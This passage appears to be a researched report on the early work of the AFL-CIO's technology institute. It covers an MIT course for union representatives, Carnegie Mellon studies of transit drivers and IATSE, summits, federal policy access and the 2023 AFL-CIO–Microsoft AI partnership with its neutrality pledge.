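The Institute had very few employees in its first two years, which is probably why it did so much of its early work through universities and member unions. The Commission had wanted a shared source of expertise that would help unions bargain over technology early and influence its design. The last of the seven tasks on the Commission's list concerned software for organisers. By the end of 2023 the Institute had made good progress on expertise and had gained access to policymakers, but it had few results on design and apparently none on organising software.

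### The MIT course

The most tangible product of the early years is an online course for union representatives. MIT Sloan's *With AFL-CIO, Kochan to Launch Course on Technology's Impact* announced that Thomas Kochan, an emeritus professor who studies employment relations, would teach representatives to negotiate about technology, starting in September 2022. Kochan designed the course with a committee of AFL-CIO representatives and Meghan Perdue of MITx, the university's online teaching arm. They built on an earlier MIT course for the general public. The Ford Foundation and two MIT education programmes paid for the work.

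Kochan's reasoning was close to the Commission's. He said unions could often negotiate only over the effects of technology, "long after the key decisions are made". The course therefore covers every stage from research and design to daily use in the workplace. Students learn to identify the problem a technology is supposed to solve, plan the technology and the work together, build the skills workers will need, and negotiate fair terms for everyone affected. A union that starts with the problem might find that the employer could solve it more cheaply by changing a shift pattern.

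The course did go online, and MIT offers it free in partnership with the Institute. *Bringing Worker Voices into Technology and Employment Strategies* runs for six weeks, at three to four hours a week. MIT later added a module on generative AI that includes a discussion with SAG-AFTRA. The module's description mentions Bard, a name Google used for its chatbot only from early 2023 to early 2024, so the course was almost certainly running by early 2024. It is unclear whether the course began on time, how many union members took it, or whether they bargained differently afterwards. Still, it gave local unions something they could use without hiring a specialist, which is what the Commission had wanted from a shared body.

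### Research with Carnegie Mellon

The Institute's partners at Carnegie Mellon studied particular jobs. The Transport Workers Union, which represents bus and train workers, set up a project called Transit Future of Work with the university and credited the AFL-CIO and the Institute with supporting it. The Amalgamated Transit Union joined later. The researchers planned focus groups with bus drivers, followed by "diary studies" in which drivers would record their experiences over a longer period.

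Before the research began, the Transport Workers already wanted to show that drivers do much more than drive, and to use the evidence in their campaign for a mandatory human operator on every transit vehicle, however automated. That is a reason for caution about the findings, though some were not especially convenient for the campaign.

In the yearlong study that followed, drivers in the United States and Canada described responding to medical emergencies and dealing with trouble between passengers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner with Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology*. They also expressed strong interest in well-designed driver assistance. But several complained about lane centring, which uses cameras to follow the markings on the road. The system was poorly calibrated for the width of a bus and beeped constantly, so they switched it off.

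A driver is the obvious person to make that complaint, and an engineer could act on it. The study is the best early example of the influence over design that the Commission had in mind, although it was meant to inform new tools and had not yet changed one. Sarah Fox and Nikolas Martelaro of Carnegie Mellon led the research, with support from a university centre backed by the U.S. Department of Transportation. The Institute's contribution was probably to bring the unions and the university together.

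Unions and researchers sometimes described the evidence differently. In May 2022 Carnegie Mellon University's transportation institute published a policy brief on automated buses. The Transport Workers Union's *Carnegie Mellon University researchers echo what TWU has long said* (2022) presented it as support for the position that human operators must stay on board. Fox's comments, as quoted by the university, were more conditional. She said tools such as pedestrian warnings could improve safety and reduce drivers' workload if agencies integrated them properly, but that automation could also create new hazards and "intensify work".

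The Block Center's 2024 study for IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, dealt more directly with bargaining. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre's staff reviewed existing research, then convened faculty groups on technology, intellectual property and governance. They met several times with the union leaders most involved in technology. The researchers produced a framework for understanding how AI affects members' roles, which the leaders could use in contract talks.

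IATSE and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios, reached a memorandum of understanding that August. The university mentions the deal straight after the framework but does not attribute any of its clauses to the framework. IATSE already had its own AI principles when it asked for the study. The framework may well have made the union's negotiators better informed, but that is not enough to credit the Institute with the contract.

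### Contract language on AI

In August 2023 Shuler told reporters that the Institute was researching contract language that could stop AI from eliminating jobs, according to Bloomberg Law. The research would also inform the federation's lobbying. In an AFL-CIO poll released the same day, 70 percent of workers said they worried about AI replacing them, and 59 percent believed a union could help.

Shuler's example shows why a clause against layoffs would not be enough. She described unionised hotel workers whose daily schedules came from an algorithm that prioritised expensive rooms, which made their shifts harder and less predictable. These workers still had their jobs, but they needed a contract that gave them some control over how the hotel assigned work.

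The Transport Workers had drafted broader language that would require managers to give advance notice of any new technology and to negotiate over how they introduce it. The union also wanted to define technology broadly enough to include driverless vehicles, zero-emission buses and on-demand services. Otherwise, an employer could argue that an on-demand bus service was just a new route plan and didn't require negotiation.

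The Institute's research grants to the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE and to SAG-AFTRA might have helped both unions bargain over technology in 2023, but there is no good evidence of what they did with the money. In January 2024 UNITE HERE's president, D. Taylor, said his union was among those that had led the way in winning the strongest contract language on technology so far, and he did not credit the Institute. At the end of 2023 the Institute's work on contract language was still mainly a stated intention, while the AFL-CIO's affiliates already had technology clauses in their contracts.

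### The technology summits

The Labor Innovation and Technology Summit is older than the Institute. SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO hosted the second summit in January 2020, and SAG-AFTRA's *Labor Innovation & Technology Summit* describes the fourth, in January 2023, so only one took place in the three years between, presumably because of the pandemic.

The unions still held the summit in Las Vegas during CES. Taylor complained that hundreds of thousands of people attended CES every year without hearing anything about how the products would affect workers. At the 2023 summit Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, opened with remarks written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier. The guests included Ballantyne, Kochan, and Julie Su, then deputy secretary of labor. The three public panels covered the effects of automation, preparing workers for it, and the ethics of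 adopting new technology.

In 2023 the Institute supported the summit alongside the teachers' and hotel workers' unions. In January 2024 it co-hosted the summit with the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA (2024) reported that another 11 unions sponsored the event, including those of airline pilots, nurses and plumbers. On the second day, union leaders met in small groups to look for strategies that would work across industries.

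Those meetings may have been more useful than the speeches. A nurses' union and a hotel union rarely face the same employer, but both may have to bargain over software that sets workloads, and one can learn from the other's mistakes. The growing sponsorship suggests that affiliates found the summit worthwhile. It's unclear whether they agreed on a common strategy there.

### Federal policy

In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named Ballantyne to the first National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the federal government's AI office. It had 27 members, according to Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* (2022). They included James Manyika of Google as vice chair, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, which sells software for managing employees. The seat put the Institute in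 regular contact with companies whose products its members would have to use or be managed by. It is hard to tell how much Ballantyne changed the committee's advice.

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Ballantyne submitted a statement to the second, on innovation, as did the investor Marc Andreessen and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist at the Block Center, also gave one, dated 24 October (Forlizzi 2023, *Statement to the US Senate*). The invitation had some value, because a forum on innovation could easily have heard only from investors, founders and engineers.

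Shuler represented the federation at another of the forums. She relayed the experience of Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's search results and AI systems for a living, according to the United Campus Workers of Georgia's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*. She argued that raters' working conditions affect the quality and reliability of results. The Institute also sent its own statement to a Senate hearing during the 2023–2024 Congress, and Senator John Hickenlooper had it added to the record, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-474* shows.

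This access did not lead to a law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reports that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation by the spring of 2026. The lack of a law is a poor measure of the Institute, since far larger lobbies also failed to get the federal laws they wanted.

The Institute had more success with the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, but only after its first three years. *Labor Meets Science Policy* (Jyotishi, 2024) reported a five-year memorandum of understanding between the two, under which the Institute would connect researchers with workers and unions, particularly in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. The agreement addresses Trumka's 2018 complaint that workers had nowhere to bargain over technology before employers bought it.

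Ballantyne, Forlizzi and the Institute's Crystal Weise went further in a 2024 article, proposing that the NSF fund partnerships between research institutions and workers' organisations. The think tank New America responded in Issues in Science and Technology that the idea was sensible, but warned that researchers lack the skills, incentives and resources to work with the public, and recommended pilot projects first. This seems right, because a laboratory that must publish quickly has little reason to spend months getting to know a union local.

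### The Microsoft partnership

The AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership on AI on 11 December 2023. Microsoft (2023) called it the first of its kind between a labour organisation and a technology company. It had three goals:

- **Education:** Microsoft's experts would teach union leaders and workers about AI, starting that winter. Workshops for particular occupations would run through 2026.
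- **Feedback:** Workers and union leaders would meet Microsoft's developers at summits the company hosted, to help design "worker-centered technology".
- **Policy:** The two organisations would jointly support apprenticeships, technical education and other measures to help workers adapt.

The announcement cited both an AFL-CIO finding that 70 percent of workers worried about being replaced and a Microsoft study in which 70 percent would hand as much work as possible to AI. These figures are compatible, because a worker can be glad to give up paperwork and still fear that the employer will go on to automate the rest of the job.

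#### The neutrality framework

The partnership also included a neutrality framework for Microsoft workers who wanted to join any AFL-CIO union. Microsoft promised not to campaign against unions, something American employers often do aggressively. The Communications Workers had already negotiated neutrality for video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax, so the framework extended an existing commitment to more workers. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources at large companies, called it "perhaps the broadest such neutrality agreement by a major American company".

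Neutrality removes an obstacle, but workers still have to want a union. Microsoft said in its 2022 labour principles that employees would "never need to organize to have a dialogue with Microsoft's leaders". GeekWire noted that, when the deal was announced, unions had made gains mostly in the company's video game subsidiaries and had not yet taken hold among its core engineers or corporate staff.

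#### What each side gained

Unions got information, a way to reach developers and a neutrality pledge that could make organising much easier. Ben Speight of the Animation Guild, part of IATSE, welcomed the pledge because Microsoft and its subsidiaries increasingly produce entertainment, according to *Early victory on the AI front* in People's World. IATSE's president, Matthew Loeb, thought the partnership's goals closely matched the union's principles on AI.

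Microsoft gained a better reputation with regulators and politicians who favoured unions. It had begun to change its approach in 2022, while seeking approval for its $68.7 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard. The CHRO Association thought the agreement might also help Microsoft avoid labour conflicts as it expanded in AI. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers, predicted at the launch that talented young people would leave other technology companies for Microsoft because of the agreement, though he probably meant this more as a compliment than a forecast.

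#### Criticism and results

Philip Freeman, a research trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, made the sharpest criticism in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*. He pointed out that the full terms were not public and that the deal was neither a collective agreement nor, apparently, any other binding contract. If Microsoft gave poor information, ignored workers' feedback or turned against unions, the AFL-CIO might have no remedy. It was also unclear whether OpenAI, which Microsoft backed and relied on for models, would take part.

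Freeman nonetheless considered the partnership significant because it dealt with the quality of jobs as well as their number. He advised European unions to develop their own AI expertise so they would not depend on companies for information. The Commission had made much the same case for the Institute.

Ben Armstrong, a researcher at MIT, described a more basic problem in SHRM's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, an article for human resources managers. He said workers may suggest ways to do a task better while the technology team is trying to automate it entirely. Full automation was usually not the cheaper or more reliable option, he said, but he thought the partnership would succeed only if workers' views led to changes in design, and would otherwise be "lip service".

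The first results were modest. In 2024 union leaders representing teachers, nurses, electrical workers and others attended a two-day summit, closed to the press, at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. GeekWire reported that when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked how feedback would affect products, he cited work with the teachers' union on automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. That may save teachers time, but it does not test Armstrong's concern, because teachers and Microsoft both want the feature. Shuler said the partners had not yet had any disagreements. Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) still listed the partnership in April 2026.

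Around the time of the announcement, 376 workers at ZeniMax won a tentative agreement with six principles for the use of AI. People's World called the timing a coincidence. The credit belongs to the Communications Workers, who had negotiated the agreement for an existing union. Workers can usually enforce a union contract through its grievance procedure, but the wider partnership does not seem to offer that protection.

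The AFL-CIO and Microsoft were the partners, and the Institute's only formal role in the announcement was to develop AI training material with the company. The federation later credited both itself and the Institute in an email, which suggests that the Institute's staff may have done much of the preparation. But the neutrality framework depended on the federation's standing and on what the Communications Workers had already won.

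### Where the seven tasks stood

The Institute did best where it could draw on other people's expertise. Within about two years it had a course and a research project, neither of which required many staff. By the end of 2023 its policy work had led to invitations and a committee seat, but workers' feedback on Microsoft's products was still only planned.

There is no public record of the Institute working on the seventh task in its early programmes. Unions already had Action Builder, and the Institute would have needed programmers and years of funding to build a rival, so leaving the job to others was probably sensible. But the Institute therefore did little directly to strengthen bargaining power, which the Commission had considered even more important than expertise.

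The AFL-CIO and the Institute later built a broader programme on AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, with principles for employers and legislators, a national education programme and links to a task force on state laws. On 26 March 2026 the federation and the Institute held a summit on the same agenda. The agenda's eight priorities included collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a role for workers in research, according to *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (National AFL-CIO News, 2026). That spring the Institute and three other organisations led a letter to Congress, which 40 groups had signed by the time it was delivered. The signatories asked for federal protections for workers that would serve as "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to pass stronger laws, the Economic Policy Institute reported.
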